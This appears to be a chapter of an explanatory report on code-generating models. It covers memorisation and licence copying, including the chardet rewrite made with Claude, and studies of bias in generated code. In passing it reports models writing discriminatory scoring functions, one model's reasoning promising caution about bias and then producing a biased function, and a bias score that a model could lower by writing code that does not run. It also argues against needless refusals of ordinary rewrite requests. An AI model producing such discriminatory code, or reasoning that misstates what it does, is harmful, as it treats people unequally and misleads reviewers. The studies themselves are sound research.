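Someone with access to the training data can test directly whether a model has memorised code. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, took 3,000 snippets of 100 tokens each from the data they had used to fine-tune six models. They gave a model the first 50 tokens of a snippet and counted the snippet as memorised if the model produced the other 50 correctly.

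To be sure the models had learned the snippets during fine-tuning, the study used code they hadn't already been trained on. The code came from 25 popular Python repositories created after the release of the newest of the six models. After the removal of duplicates and near-duplicates, the repositories contained 1,346 files and about 2.6 million tokens.

Models were most likely to memorise snippets that were frequent and had low entropy, meaning that each token was easy to predict from those before it. Memorisation also increased with model size and became more established as fine-tuning went on. A standard licence header is frequent and predictable, and reciting one does its author no harm. A long, unusual function is less likely to be memorised, but copying it would be far more serious. A single memorisation rate is therefore a poor measure of copyright risk, and Catal and colleagues sensibly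 separate licences, documentation, code and data structures.

Outsiders usually don't have a model's training data, but they can still detect copying by comparing the model's output with public code. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* did this with ChatGPT.

*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) covers roughly 6,900 methods, which are functions that belong to a class. Of these, 102 (1.48%) had an average similarity above 0.7 to existing copyleft code. The number rose to 232 (3.35%) when the researchers used each method's highest score instead. The highest score is more relevant to a programmer who generates several versions and keeps one.

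ChatGPT was more likely to produce code similar to existing code when the prompt contained the whole class rather than just the comment describing the method. This matters for coding agents because they read far more of a project than a single comment. Similarity doesn't prove copying, though, because two programmers who independently write the same short, routine method will often produce nearly the same lines.

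A different approach needs neither the training data nor a database of public code. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) change a prompt slightly and measure how much worse the model does. The idea is that small changes do more harm when a model relies on memory, which requires the exact prompt from training, than when it has learned to do the task. In their example, small errors in the prompt made GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem abruptly worse, while its completions of a recent BBC article worsened gradually.

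They define the memorisation advantage as the difference between the probability that a model gives the right output for a familiar input and for a similar unfamiliar one:

advantage = |p(y | x) − p(y | x′)|

Here x is an input from the training data, x′ is a slightly altered version, and y is the output. In practice, they alter each input by increasing amounts, ask for three answers at each level, and record the largest fall in performance between consecutive levels. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on the original prompt and 0.88, 0.40 and 0.38 on increasingly altered versions. Its sensitivity is 0.48, the fall from 0.88 to 0.40.

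Djiré and colleagues tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity reached 0.8 on some benchmarks, including APPS, a set of programming problems, while QwenCoder's stayed below 0.4 on most. StarCoder's high sensitivity on APPS makes sense because its training data included APPS. Sensitivity was below 0.3 when models summarised code and between 0.4 and 0.7 when they wrote tests.

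Sensitivity was below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security repairs, and between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other tests of program repair. These low scores were surprising because researchers had long suspected that models had memorised both collections. Djiré and colleagues take them as a sign that the models were generalising. That may be right, but sensitivity could also be low if the models did badly on the original prompts and so had little room to get worse.

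High sensitivity is also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail on altered prompts because it never learned the underlying skill, not because it memorised the answer. The method is useful for deciding whether to trust a benchmark score, but it can't show that a particular function is a copy, so it would be of little help to a programmer or a court.

### Training that limits memorisation

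Catal and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can influence a model. In ordinary training, the developer averages the corrections suggested by a batch of examples and adjusts the model accordingly. With differential privacy, the developer first shrinks any correction larger than a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the average. Catal and colleagues set the limit at 1.5, so a correction of size 6 would shrink to 1.5. An unusual snippet can then no longer pull the model strongly towards reproducing it.

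The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). For any possible result of training,

P(result with the snippet) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. Catal and colleagues used values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for ε. Ignoring δ, including a snippet can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely at the strictest setting and 2.7 times at the middle one. At the loosest setting the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees almost nothing, though the noise may still reduce memorisation in practice.

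Differential privacy substantially reduced memorisation of every type of snippet, and it helped most with the types that models had memorised most. It made the models slightly worse at predicting the next token, but they wrote working code about as well as before and in some cases better. Training time and energy use didn't change significantly. The results are encouraging for a company that wants to fine-tune a model on its own code without exposing that code to outsiders.

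The method is less promising as a general way to stop models copying code. Catal and colleagues applied it only to fine-tuning, so it does nothing about code that a model memorised in its original training. The guarantee also covers only one training example at a time. If the same function appears in ten examples, the exponent grows tenfold, and the strict limit of 1.1 becomes 2.7. Differential privacy therefore gives the least protection to the functions that a model is most likely to memorise. Popular open-source functions appear in thousands of repositories, often with small changes that make the duplicates hard to remove.

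### How often models copy and name the licence

To show that a model copied a function, researchers have to rule out that it wrote the same code independently. *LiCoEval*, a benchmark presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, sets a standard for this called striking similarity. The standard, based on a study of existing code, is a level of resemblance that independent creation couldn't plausibly explain. *LiCoEval* tested 14 models, and even among the best performers, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to existing open-source code.

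Copying code is often allowed if the programmer follows the licence, so the benchmark also tests whether a model can identify the licence of the code it reproduces. Most of the models couldn't do this accurately, especially with copyleft licences. Errors with these licences are the most serious because a programmer who unknowingly copies GPL code may have to release their own program's source or rewrite part of it, while one who copies permissively licensed code usually only has to add a notice.

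*LiCoEval*'s rates can't be compared directly with GitHub's report that fewer than one percent of Copilot's suggestions match public code, because GitHub's number comes from everyday use and includes matches on routine code, which *LiCoEval* tries to exclude. Both suggest that only a small share of suggestions are copies. But a programmer who accepts 2,000 suggestions a year at a copying rate of 0.5% would accept about ten copies, probably without noticing.

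An earlier benchmark, *CodeIPPrompt* (2023), used prompts built from licensed code to provoke copying and found violations in every open model and commercial product it covered. *CodeIPPrompt* attributes the problem to the large amount of restrictively licensed code in the training data. Developers had included some of this code deliberately and some because it carried the wrong licence. Training only on code labelled as permissively licensed would therefore reduce the problem but not eliminate it, since a project with an MIT licence may contain a function copied from GPL code.

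A model may be unable to name the licence because its training data contained the same function in dozens of projects, some with the wrong licence and some with none. Looking the code up is much more reliable than asking the model to recall the right licence.

### Filters and licence references

GitHub's filter for Copilot checks each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters, against public code. If the filter isn't set to block matches, the user can see where the matching code appears and under what licence. Amazon built a similar feature into CodeWhisperer, later renamed Amazon Q Developer. When a suggestion resembles public code, the assistant can log the source and its licence, and users can choose not to receive such suggestions.

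Showing the programmer the source and licence of matching code is often more useful than blocking the suggestion. If the code has an MIT licence, the programmer can keep it and add the licence notice. If it has a GPL licence and the project is closed-source, the programmer can ask for a different version.

Matching has trouble deciding what counts as the same code. Suppose a GPL-licensed project contains this function, which smooths a list of numbers by averaging neighbouring values:

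```python
def moving_average(values, window):
    total = sum(values[:window])
    result = [total / window]
    for i in range(window, len(values)):
        total += values[i] - values[i - window]
        result.append(total / window)
    return result
```

A model might produce the following:

```python
def smooth(xs, n):
    acc = sum(xs[:n])
    out = [acc / n]
    for k in range(n, len(xs)):
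        acc += xs[k] - xs[k - n]
        out.append(acc / n)
    return out
```

The second function does the same thing in the same order, and only the names differ. The longest run of characters the two share is 13, including spaces, so a filter that looked for an identical run of 150 characters would miss the copying. A court might not protect such a short function, but the same renaming would also hide the copying of a thousand lines from the filter.

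Now suppose the model begins a program with these lines, which read options from the command line:

```python
import argparse
parser = argparse.ArgumentParser()
parser.add_argument("--verbose", action="store_true")
parser.add_argument("--output")
args = parser.parse_args()
```

This snippet is 163 characters long, and many programs probably contain identical code, because the standard library leaves little choice about how to write it. The filter would flag it even though no one could reasonably claim it as their own. If the filter also blocked it, the programmer would lose an ordinary suggestion.

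If a filter replaced every name with a placeholder before comparing code, it would catch the smoothing function, because the two versions would be identical. It would also match more unrelated code, since many short loops differ only in their names. Raising the minimum length of a match would reduce these false alarms but would miss shorter copies. The filter could reduce both kinds of error by giving less weight to code that appears in many unrelated projects, though it might then treat a widely copied GPL function as boilerplate.

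The reference can also be wrong, because a filter can find a matching file and report its licence but can't easily tell whether that file is the original. If ten projects contain the same function under three different licences, the tool should show all ten. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents a research tool that looks for the likely origin and licence of generated code. Since the match is not certain, a programmer would still need to open the source and check its history for important code.

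### The rewrite of chardet

A filter does not help when someone deliberately produces code that looks different. This issue became public in March 2026 in a dispute over chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a copyleft licence that is less demanding than the GPL but still requires modified versions to carry the same terms. Dan Blanchard had maintained it since 2012. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) reports that the LGPL had kept chardet out of Python's standard library, and that Blanchard complained in 2021 that he had no way to change the licence.

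Blanchard then released version 7.0.0, which he had written using Anthropic's Claude and described as a complete rewrite, under the permissive MIT licence. Pilgrim objected within days that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. In his view, it didn't matter that the code was new, because the maintainers knew the old code well, and using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

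Pilgrim was referring to a clean room, the usual safeguard for such rewrites. One team studies the original program and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the description. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, recalls that Compaq used this method to clone the basic software of IBM's PC in 1982. The work used to take teams of engineers weeks or months, but coding agents can do a version of it in hours.

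Blanchard admitted he hadn't kept the two roles separate. He argued that a clean room is only a way to ensure the new code doesn't derive from the old, and that he could show directly that it didn't. JPlag, a program that detects plagiarism in source code, found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release. Other releases were mostly 80% to 93% similar to one another. Blanchard said he had started in an empty folder without the old code, told Claude not to base anything on code under the GPL or LGPL, and reviewed every part of the result.

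This account doesn't quite match the published plan, in which Willison found that Claude had consulted one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties. This may not matter much legally, because such a list is mostly facts, which copyright protects weakly if at all. But it shows that telling an agent to avoid certain code isn't enough. Blocking its access to the old files would have been more reliable and given the maintainer better evidence.

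Claude had probably also seen chardet in training, though no one outside Anthropic can check this. If so, the agent resembled a programmer who had read the original years ago, even if it started from an empty folder. The same doubt arose when a programmer offered the OpenBSD operating system a driver written by ChatGPT and Claude Code. He claimed that nobody had read the Linux source files to make it, but other developers worried that it might derive from Linux's GPL-licensed version, which the models had almost certainly seen.

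The low similarity score rules out line-by-line copying, but it is less useful for detecting copied structure, which copyright can sometimes protect too. Corbet points out that a Lisp translation of chardet would also share little text with the original, yet most people would agree that it was derived from it. A user can likewise ask a model to write the same program in a different style.

Even so, Blanchard seems to have the better legal argument. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the current versions of the GPL and LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified any protected expression surviving from earlier versions. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker thinks this is probably right under copyright law. Willison also leans towards Blanchard's side but finds both positions credible. None of this is a court ruling, and Pilgrim's case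 would be much stronger if someone found a distinctive piece of the old code in the new version.

The rewrite did more than change the licence. A reader commenting on Corbet's article cites the release notes, which report that the new version is 30 times faster and raises accuracy on the project's tests from 88.2% to 98.1%. These gains make it harder to dismiss the project as a disguised copy, though they wouldn't excuse an infringement.

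Much of the anger seems to have been about the name. Blanchard released the new code as the next version of chardet and kept the functions that other programs call, so anyone who updated the library received the new code. Corbet thinks a new library under a different name would have caused far less trouble. Meeker sees the name as a question of trademark rather than copyright, and suggests that Blanchard's years of work may have earned him control of the name.

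Later in March, Blanchard changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which doesn't require users to keep a notice. According to chardet's changelog, the change also applies to all earlier 7.x releases. Meeker explains that Blanchard wanted to avoid the question of whether anyone can own the copyright in AI-generated code. If nobody can, the MIT licence's notice requirement may have no legal force. The change doesn't resolve Pilgrim's objection, because a person who has no right to release code under one permissive licence can't release it under another.

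The uncertainty affects everyone who distributes the library. In July 2026, Anavi (2026) proposed an update for Yocto, a project for building embedded Linux systems, and recorded that the licence had changed from MIT to 0BSD. Another developer replied that the previous licence was clearly the LGPL. Companies that build products with Yocto rely on such records to know what they must publish, so they may have to take a position on a dispute they had no part in.

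### What a model can do about a rewrite

Claude seems to have had no good reason to refuse in this case. Blanchard asked for a new program with the same function as an old one, and copyright generally doesn't protect a program's function. He also told the agent to avoid copyleft code, as a careful lawyer would have advised. Refusing such requests would hinder ordinary competition between programs.

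A model has grounds to decline when a user says they want to hide where someone else's code came from, as in the earlier example of the GPL function. But asking a model to "tidy up" the same code and rename its variables is one of the most common requests in programming.

Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's own processors, reported in November 2026 that people had taken unfinished features from developers' personal copies of the project. According to its statement in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), they published the code without credit or used a language model to rewrite it and hide its origin. The project responded by moving all its repositories from the MIT licence to the GPL.

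Asahi's statement concedes too much in saying that the MIT licence explicitly allows this behaviour. The licence allows people to sell the code and keep their changes secret, but it requires them to keep the copyright notice in any substantial copy, so publishing the code without credit would seem to break the old licence too. The GPL adds a duty to publish the source of any modified version that someone distributes. It's FOSS's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* says that this will make copying easier to spot, and notes that Asahi named no one, so outsiders can't examine the evidence.

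The GPL helps only if the rewritten code still counts as derived from the original. If a rewrite like chardet's is independent, a competitor could do the same with Asahi's code whatever its licence. A quick rewrite that keeps the structure and changes the names is much more likely to infringe than chardet's version, which its maintainer redesigned from a new plan. So the GPL protects Asahi mainly against the careless copying that Asahi described.

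Coding agents could make these disputes easier to settle by keeping a record of every file they read. Blanchard published his plans, which is how Willison found the one file Claude had consulted. A programmer who wants to show that a rewrite is independent could keep such a log, and the lack of one might count against someone who claimed to have worked from scratch.

### The law on copied output

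The best-known lawsuit over a code model is *Doe v. GitHub*, which anonymous programmers filed in California in November 2022 against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. One of their main arguments was that Copilot breaks a US law against removing copyright information, because it reproduces code without the author's name and licence. They didn't claim ordinary copyright infringement. In June 2024, the judge dismissed the claim about removing copyright information because the programmers hadn't shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their code. He let them continue with a claim that the companies had broken open-source licences. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, later agreed to consider whether the law on removing copyright information requires a copy to be identical.

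The judge's requirement has the same weakness as an exact-match filter. A model that reproduced the smoothing function word for word without its notice might break the law, but under this requirement it would not if it also renamed the variables. A programmer whose code was copied this way might still have an ordinary infringement claim, but would have to prove that the model copied protected expression and didn't just solve the same problem in the obvious way.

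The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Those that sign its copyright chapter promise to collect only material they can lawfully access and to respect machine-readable requests not to use it, such as those in a website's robots.txt file. They also promise to take complaints from copyright holders.

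Opting out this way doesn't suit programmers well, because a programmer who publishes code on GitHub doesn't control GitHub's robots.txt file. It is also unclear whether a GPL notice in the code would count as a request not to train on it, since the GPL lets people use the code under certain conditions.

The commitments about output are more relevant to refusals. Signatories promise to take proportionate technical measures against output that reproduces training material in an infringing way, and to ban infringing uses in their terms. A matching filter fits the first commitment much better than a trained refusal does. Providers of open-source models can meet the second by warning users in the documentation. If someone runs the model without a filter, that warning may be the only one of these safeguards left.

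## Biased code

Unlike copied code, biased code has no original for a filter to match, so researchers have to test how it treats different people.

Refusal can prevent biased code only when a user explicitly asks for it, as in the requests in Hammurabi's Code. Even when no one asks for bias, a model may answer an ordinary request with a function that discriminates, or it may give some users worse code, or none at all, because of who they are. If a model already serves some users worse than others, more refusals could widen that gap.

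### Changing one attribute at a time

The usual test gives a function two people who differ in one protected attribute and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a model writes this function for a charity:

```python
def qualifies_for_grant(income, age, sex):
    if income < 20000 and age < 60:
        return True
    return False
```

For a woman of 35 with an income of 15,000, the function returns True. If the tester changes only her age to 65, it returns False, so the result depends on age. Changing only her sex makes no difference. In general, a function f is biased with respect to an attribute p if

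f(x, p) ≠ f(x, p′)

for some two values p and p′, where x stands for all the other inputs and stays the same.

The tester has to choose the values well, since ages of 20, 35 and 50 wouldn't have revealed the cut-off at 60. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* and compared its results with human labels for one model's functions. The test found 141 of 153 cases of bias and raised no false alarms. It missed some functions that treat people over 65 differently, because none of its test ages was that high. Adding more values caught every case but lengthened the testing from about a minute to more than an hour. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human labellers and the test both counted any change in the result as bias.

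The Code Bias Score is the percentage of functions that are biased:

Code Bias Score = biased functions / functions tested × 100

Suppose a model writes 200 functions and 20 don't run. Of the 180 that do, 36 depend on age and 30 on sex, including 12 that depend on both. That makes 54 biased functions of the 180, a score of 30%. The separate scores for age (20%) and sex (16.7%) add up to more than 30% because 12 functions count towards both.

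How a study counts the broken functions can change the score. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (Rabbi, Ling and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out, which gives 54 out of 180, or 30%. Huang and colleagues had people read the broken functions and included them in the total. If the readers found bias in four of the 20, the score would be 58 out of 200, or 29%. Treating all 20 as unbiased would lower it to 27%, so under that rule a model could improve its score by writing code that doesn't run.

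A single run also understates how often a user who tries again will get biased code. In tests by Huang and colleagues, 52% of GPT-4 Turbo's functions depended on age. Over five runs, 84% of the tasks produced such a function at least once, and 18% did every time. If every task had been equally likely to produce one, those figures would have been about 97% and 4%, so some tasks evidently produce age-dependent code much more often than others.

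### When age or sex belongs in the code

Code that depends on age or sex isn't always unfair. The standard formula for estimating kidney function from a blood test uses both, and leaving them out would make the estimates worse. An older version also used race, which US kidney specialists recommended dropping in 2021. Whether an attribute belongs in medical code can therefore depend on current medical opinion, which a language model may not know.

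The one-attribute test would flag the kidney formula for both age and sex. Huang and colleagues treat age, region, sex, education, occupation and race as protected in all their tasks, which include estimating insurance fees and assessing job applicants. By that standard, a function that favors applicants with an engineering degree for an engineering job counts as biased. About 31% of GPT-4's functions depended on education, so its overall score of about 60% probably includes some sensible code.

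Solar, the testing system that Rabbi and colleagues use, partly solves this by listing, for each task, the related attributes that the function should use and the sensitive ones it should ignore. Age is a related attribute for some licences, for example. In another benchmark, FairCoder, age is sensitive when a function scores job applicants but not when it ranks patients for treatment. Someone still has to write these lists, and people will disagree about some entries. A model that uses sex in a medical function should probably explain why in a comment, so that a reviewer can check it.

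### The studies of 2023

*Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to measure bias in generated code. Each prompt gave the model two complete functions, which pick out bad cars and delicious apples, and the first line of a third for it to complete, such as `find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity)`. Combining 49 adjectives with eight attributes gave 392 prompts, and each model completed every prompt ten times.

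The Code Bias Score, which here came from a classifier trained on human labels, rose with model size. It was 9.36% for the smallest CodeGen model (350 million parameters) and 62.65% for the largest (6.1 billion). Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub Copilot at the time, scored 82.64%.

These scores are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary programming. The labellers counted a function as biased if it named any real group, and as acceptable if it named none or was meaningless. The third function can only be sensibly completed by naming a group, so a weak model that wrote nonsense looked less biased than a capable one. This may explain much of the apparent effect of model size. The choice of adjective hardly mattered, since Codex scored 82.38% with randomly chosen positive words such as "stylish" and 81.90% with randomly chosen negative ones. When the researchers removed the two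 example functions, the scores of the two models they checked fell to zero. The models seem to have been continuing the pattern in the examples, but the result was still offensive code that a completion tool shouldn't produce.

Huang and colleagues criticised these prompts as unrealistic and wrote requests in ordinary language. A typical request is for a function to assess a job applicant, with a list of attributes the model may use, including age and sex. GPT-4 generated 3,000 scenarios about income, employment and health insurance. The researchers removed duplicates, irrelevant requests and those that openly invited bias, such as predicting creditworthiness from gender, which left 334. The study therefore measures bias in answers to ordinary requests, though listing sex as a possible input may imply that the user wants it used.

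All five models wrote biased functions. Across the models, 13% to 49% of functions depended on sex and 12% to 52% on age, but no more than 3% on race. The models had apparently learned to avoid using race much more thoroughly than age.

The study then tried several remedies. The table gives the percentage of functions with any bias. The instruction named the protected attributes and told the model to avoid bias. For the last column, the model received the results of the one-attribute tests and had to correct its own code.

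| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and two examples | Instruction and step-by-step reasoning | The same reasoning with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 CodeChat | 17.96 | 31.14 | 33.83 | 33.53 | 6.29 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 60.78 | 59.88 | 45.21 | 35.63 | 7.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.51 | 35.33 | 64.97 | 38.92 | 10.18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.05 | 40.42 | 60.78 | 27.54 | 0.30 |
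| GPT-4 | 59.88 | 36.23 | 68.56 | 32.34 | 4.79 |

Instructions to avoid bias were unreliable and sometimes increased it, but they worked well where a model identified the problem. The plain instruction cut the dependence on sex in GPT-4 Turbo's code from 33.53% to 1.80%, but cut the dependence on age only from 51.80% to 20.96%. When shown its own biased functions, GPT-3.5 Turbo identified the age bias in fewer than one in five. Test results help because they show which attribute to remove.

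The drop to 0.30% probably overstates the repairs' success, because the same kind of test both guided the repairs and measured the result. A repair can also damage the function. The researchers checked ten pairs of original and repaired functions by hand, and in three pairs the repaired function no longer did the same job as the original.

### FairCoder and Solar

*FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on hiring for 540 occupations, admission to 320 university majors and priority for 95 medical treatments. The prompt gives the model an example function that scores people on harmless attributes, and the model writes a similar one from a list that also includes sensitive attributes. Because the example adds or subtracts points for every attribute it receives, a model that copies this pattern will score people by sex or race. The benchmark therefore probably exaggerates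 how often an ordinary request would lead to bias.

FairCoder also defines its refusal rate, R, unusually, as the share of responses that don't use sensitive attributes. A complete function that scores applicants only by their skills therefore counts as a refusal, although it is the best answer. A high R is desirable, but it doesn't mean that a model declines requests.

A second number, E, measures how evenly the model treats groups when it does use a sensitive attribute. It is the normalised entropy of the points that each group receives, which is 1 if all groups receive the same and 0 if one group receives everything. FairCoder combines the two numbers:

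FairScore = R + E − R × E

A model can get a high FairScore even when its code is biased. If a model leaves sex out of 60% of its functions and gives men two points for every one it gives women in the rest, E is about 0.92 and the FairScore is 0.6 + 0.92 − 0.55, or about 0.97. A model that used sex in every function, with the same two-to-one preference, would score 0.92.

The models scored between 0.63 (CodeGemma 7B) and 0.93 (Qwen2.5-Coder 7B) on writing functions, and GPT-4o scored 0.86. These scores are not reassuring by the measure's own standard. Du and colleagues found that most models preferred younger job applicants and applicants from rich families, and that all of them gave university applicants more points if their parents had advanced degrees. The preferences didn't always follow familiar stereotypes, since most models gave Hispanic applicants extra points. GPT models sometimes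 added points for women and explained that this promoted diversity, which is still unequal treatment under the test.

FairCoder also asks models to write unit tests, which are small checks that a function works. The model must invent example people for the tests, and the benchmark records their sex and race. Nine of the 11 models scored worse on this task than on writing functions. When asked for a person at high risk of HIV, models frequently invented a Black man. These examples aren't used to make decisions about real people, so they are less harmful than a biased scoring function. However, a program tested on only one group may fail for others.

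*Bias Unveiled* (2024) introduced Solar, and Rabbi and colleagues have since applied it to 343 tasks, such as deciding who is suited to journalism or qualifies for a benefit. In each task, the model receives a description of a person with related and sensitive attributes and a neutral sentence about what the function should do, but no example to copy. The study came out in 2026 and tested four models that were already old by then. Their Code Bias Scores ranged from 28.34% for CodeLlama 70B to 60.58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Claude 3 Haiku at 36.33%.

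Only 4.31% of Claude 3 Haiku's functions depended on race, but those that did strongly favoured particular groups. The four models favoured different races, which suggests that the bias came from each model's training rather than from the tasks.

Sampling settings mattered far more than they did for the harmful requests in *Code Red!*. CodeLlama's score rose from 28.50% at the default temperature to 65.19% at a low one, while Google's codechat-bison fell from 40.06% to 19.36%. Developers should therefore test for bias at the temperature their product will use.

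### Whether reasoning reduces bias

Current models often write out their reasoning before the code. This could help a model identify sex as irrelevant to a job, or it could increase a stereotype's influence on the code. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open models with and without reasoning on FairCoder's function-writing tasks.

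Five of the nine models were standard models, which reasoned only when the prompt said "Let's think step-by-step!". The other four normally reason by themselves, and the researchers switched this off for the comparison. The prompts never mentioned fairness. Each prompt had ten versions with the attributes in different orders, so that position wouldn't decide the outcome. Two programs then analyzed the code without running it. One looked for rules that gave groups different numbers of points, and the other, PyLint, measured quality by checking the Python code for errors and poor style.

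On average, reasoning lowered the share of biased functions from 64% to 40%. It also lowered the average quality score from 0.72 to 0.59.

| Model | Biased without reasoning | Biased with reasoning | Quality without reasoning | Quality with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78% | 21% | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 56% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 56% | 36% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
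| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 51% | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 14B | 71% | 59% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 65% | 58% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 47% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60% | 64% | 0.81 | 0.82 |

(The study prints the two quality scores for Llama 3.1 8B the other way round, but its results for the separate tasks show a fall.)

The four models with the largest drops in bias were the only ones whose code quality fell sharply. For the other five, reasoning lowered the average share of biased functions only from about 61% to 56%. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models concentrated on fairness at the expense of the code. Some responses may also have contained no usable scoring rule, and so couldn't contain a biased one. If so, part of the measured drop in bias came from code that didn't work. The study shows that reasoning and bias are connected, but it is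 weak evidence that reasoning makes working code much fairer.

Sun and colleagues conclude that prompted reasoning reduces bias more than built-in reasoning does. That is true of most of the models, but Qwen3 32B, which has built-in reasoning, ended up with the least bias of all.

To see where the bias came from, the researchers had GPT-5.1 label the models' written reasoning as biased or unbiased. Its labels matched human ones in 82% of 216 cases. Biased reasoning was much more likely to lead to biased code, but unbiased reasoning sometimes did too, so the code still has to be tested. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that it should be cautious about bias, then produced a function that added a point for applicants who were male or from a minority.

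Longer reasoning had a similar trade-off. When Sun and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning limit from 64 to 2,048 tokens, the share of biased functions fell from 56% to 35% and quality fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Neither changed much for Qwen3 8B.

### Detecting biased reasoning

Sun and colleagues also built ProbeDebias, which looks for bias in the reasoning before the model writes any code. It adds a fixed sentence to the end of the reasoning, saying that the reasoning contains bias based on sensitive attributes. It then measures how strongly the model expected that sentence:

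loss = −(1/m) × Σ log p(token t | the reasoning and the earlier tokens)

Here m is the number of tokens in the added sentence. The loss is about 0.22 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. A low loss suggests that the sentence fits, so ProbeDebias flags the reasoning as biased. A small add-on to the model, trained on labelled examples, makes biased reasoning easier to distinguish from unbiased reasoning.

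ProbeDebias caught about 86% of the reasoning labelled as biased, and about 90% of the reasoning it flagged had that label. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 87.76%, compared with 68.86% for a simple keyword search and 83.22% for the best alternative. But most of the labels came from GPT-5.1 and sometimes differed from people's, so the score partly measures how closely ProbeDebias matches GPT-5.1.

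When ProbeDebias flags reasoning as biased, a larger model, Qwen3-Max, rewrites it without the bias, and the original model writes code from the new version. Across five models, this cut the share of biased functions from 56% to 9%, and quality barely changed (0.77 to 0.76). Removing bias accounted for only part of the drop. In a separate test on one model, the share fell from 58% to 30% when Qwen3-Max only shortened the flagged reasoning.

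ProbeDebias did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. On 32 tasks from Solar, it reduced the share of biased programs from 60.0% to 54.4%. That is 18 fewer biased programs out of 320, which could plausibly be due to chance. The method had learned from FairCoder's tasks, which all have a similar form, and it may have learned what bias looks like in those tasks rather than in general.

### Comparing the remedies

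The table compares remedies from three studies. In Solar, code is correct if it uses the related attributes and ignores the sensitive ones, so correctness partly measures fairness too.

| Remedy | Models | Biased code before and after | Effect on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction with step-by-step reasoning (Rabbi and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60.58% to 72.65% | Correctness fell from 66.60% to 62.59% |
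| Feedback from tests, with step-by-step reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 59.88% to 4.79% | Three of ten sampled functions changed their job |
| Screening and rewriting the reasoning (Sun and colleagues) | Five open models | 56% to 9% | Quality went from 0.77 to 0.76 |
| The same method on Solar tasks (Sun and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0% to 54.4% | Correctness rose from 74.1% to 75.5% |

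Instructions are easy to add but are the least dependable remedy. Rabbi and colleagues found that telling models to think step by step and ensure fairness clearly increased bias in two of four models and slightly reduced it in CodeLlama. The figures for Claude 3 Haiku, the fourth model, match those from a run without the instruction, so they may be a mistake. When the prompt also described the model as a "fair and impartial" developer, three of the four were more biased than with no instruction. In FairCoder, a system prompt against bias raised Llama 2's scores but lowered one of Llama 3's.

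These results seem to contradict the finding that reasoning reduces bias. The studies used different prompts and models, and they also treated broken code differently. Solar counts only functions that run, so a model can't lower its bias score by writing worse code. Solar's results are therefore more trustworthy on how reasoning affects bias in working programs, although its models are older.

Instructions might work better in newer models, which follow them more closely. None of these studies tested the leading models of 2026, so developers who rely on an instruction should measure its effect on the model they use.

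Feedback from tests has the clearest advantage because tests check what the function does. It requires code that runs and a list of attributes that shouldn't affect the result. The developer should also run ordinary tests to make sure the repaired function still works. A coding agent that already runs tests could add bias tests with little extra work. The developer could save some attribute values for the final check, because repairs can look better than they are when they're scored on the same tests used for feedback.

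Rabbi and colleagues propose a method that reviews code for bias without running it. One agent reads the task and decides which attributes the function needs, and others review the code and rewrite it if it uses any other attribute. The researchers report 65.1% less bias than with a single developer agent, and a rise in correctness from 75.80% to 83.97%. The method forbids any attribute that the task doesn't clearly need. This is a sensible default for hiring, but in medicine it could remove a patient's sex from a function whose author thought its relevance was obvious.

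### Stand-ins for protected attributes

A simpler remedy is to delete sex and ethnicity from the function's inputs. The function then passes every one-attribute test for them, because the test has no sex or ethnicity input to change. But other inputs can carry much of the same information, as a postcode might in the loan score discussed earlier.

Suppose that 80% of one ethnic group lives in the north of a city and 80% of another lives in the south. A lender's function requires an income of 30,000 in the north and 40,000 in the south. If 1,000 people from each group apply and all of them earn 35,000, the function approves 800 from the first group and 200 from the second, even though it never uses ethnicity and the two groups have identical incomes.

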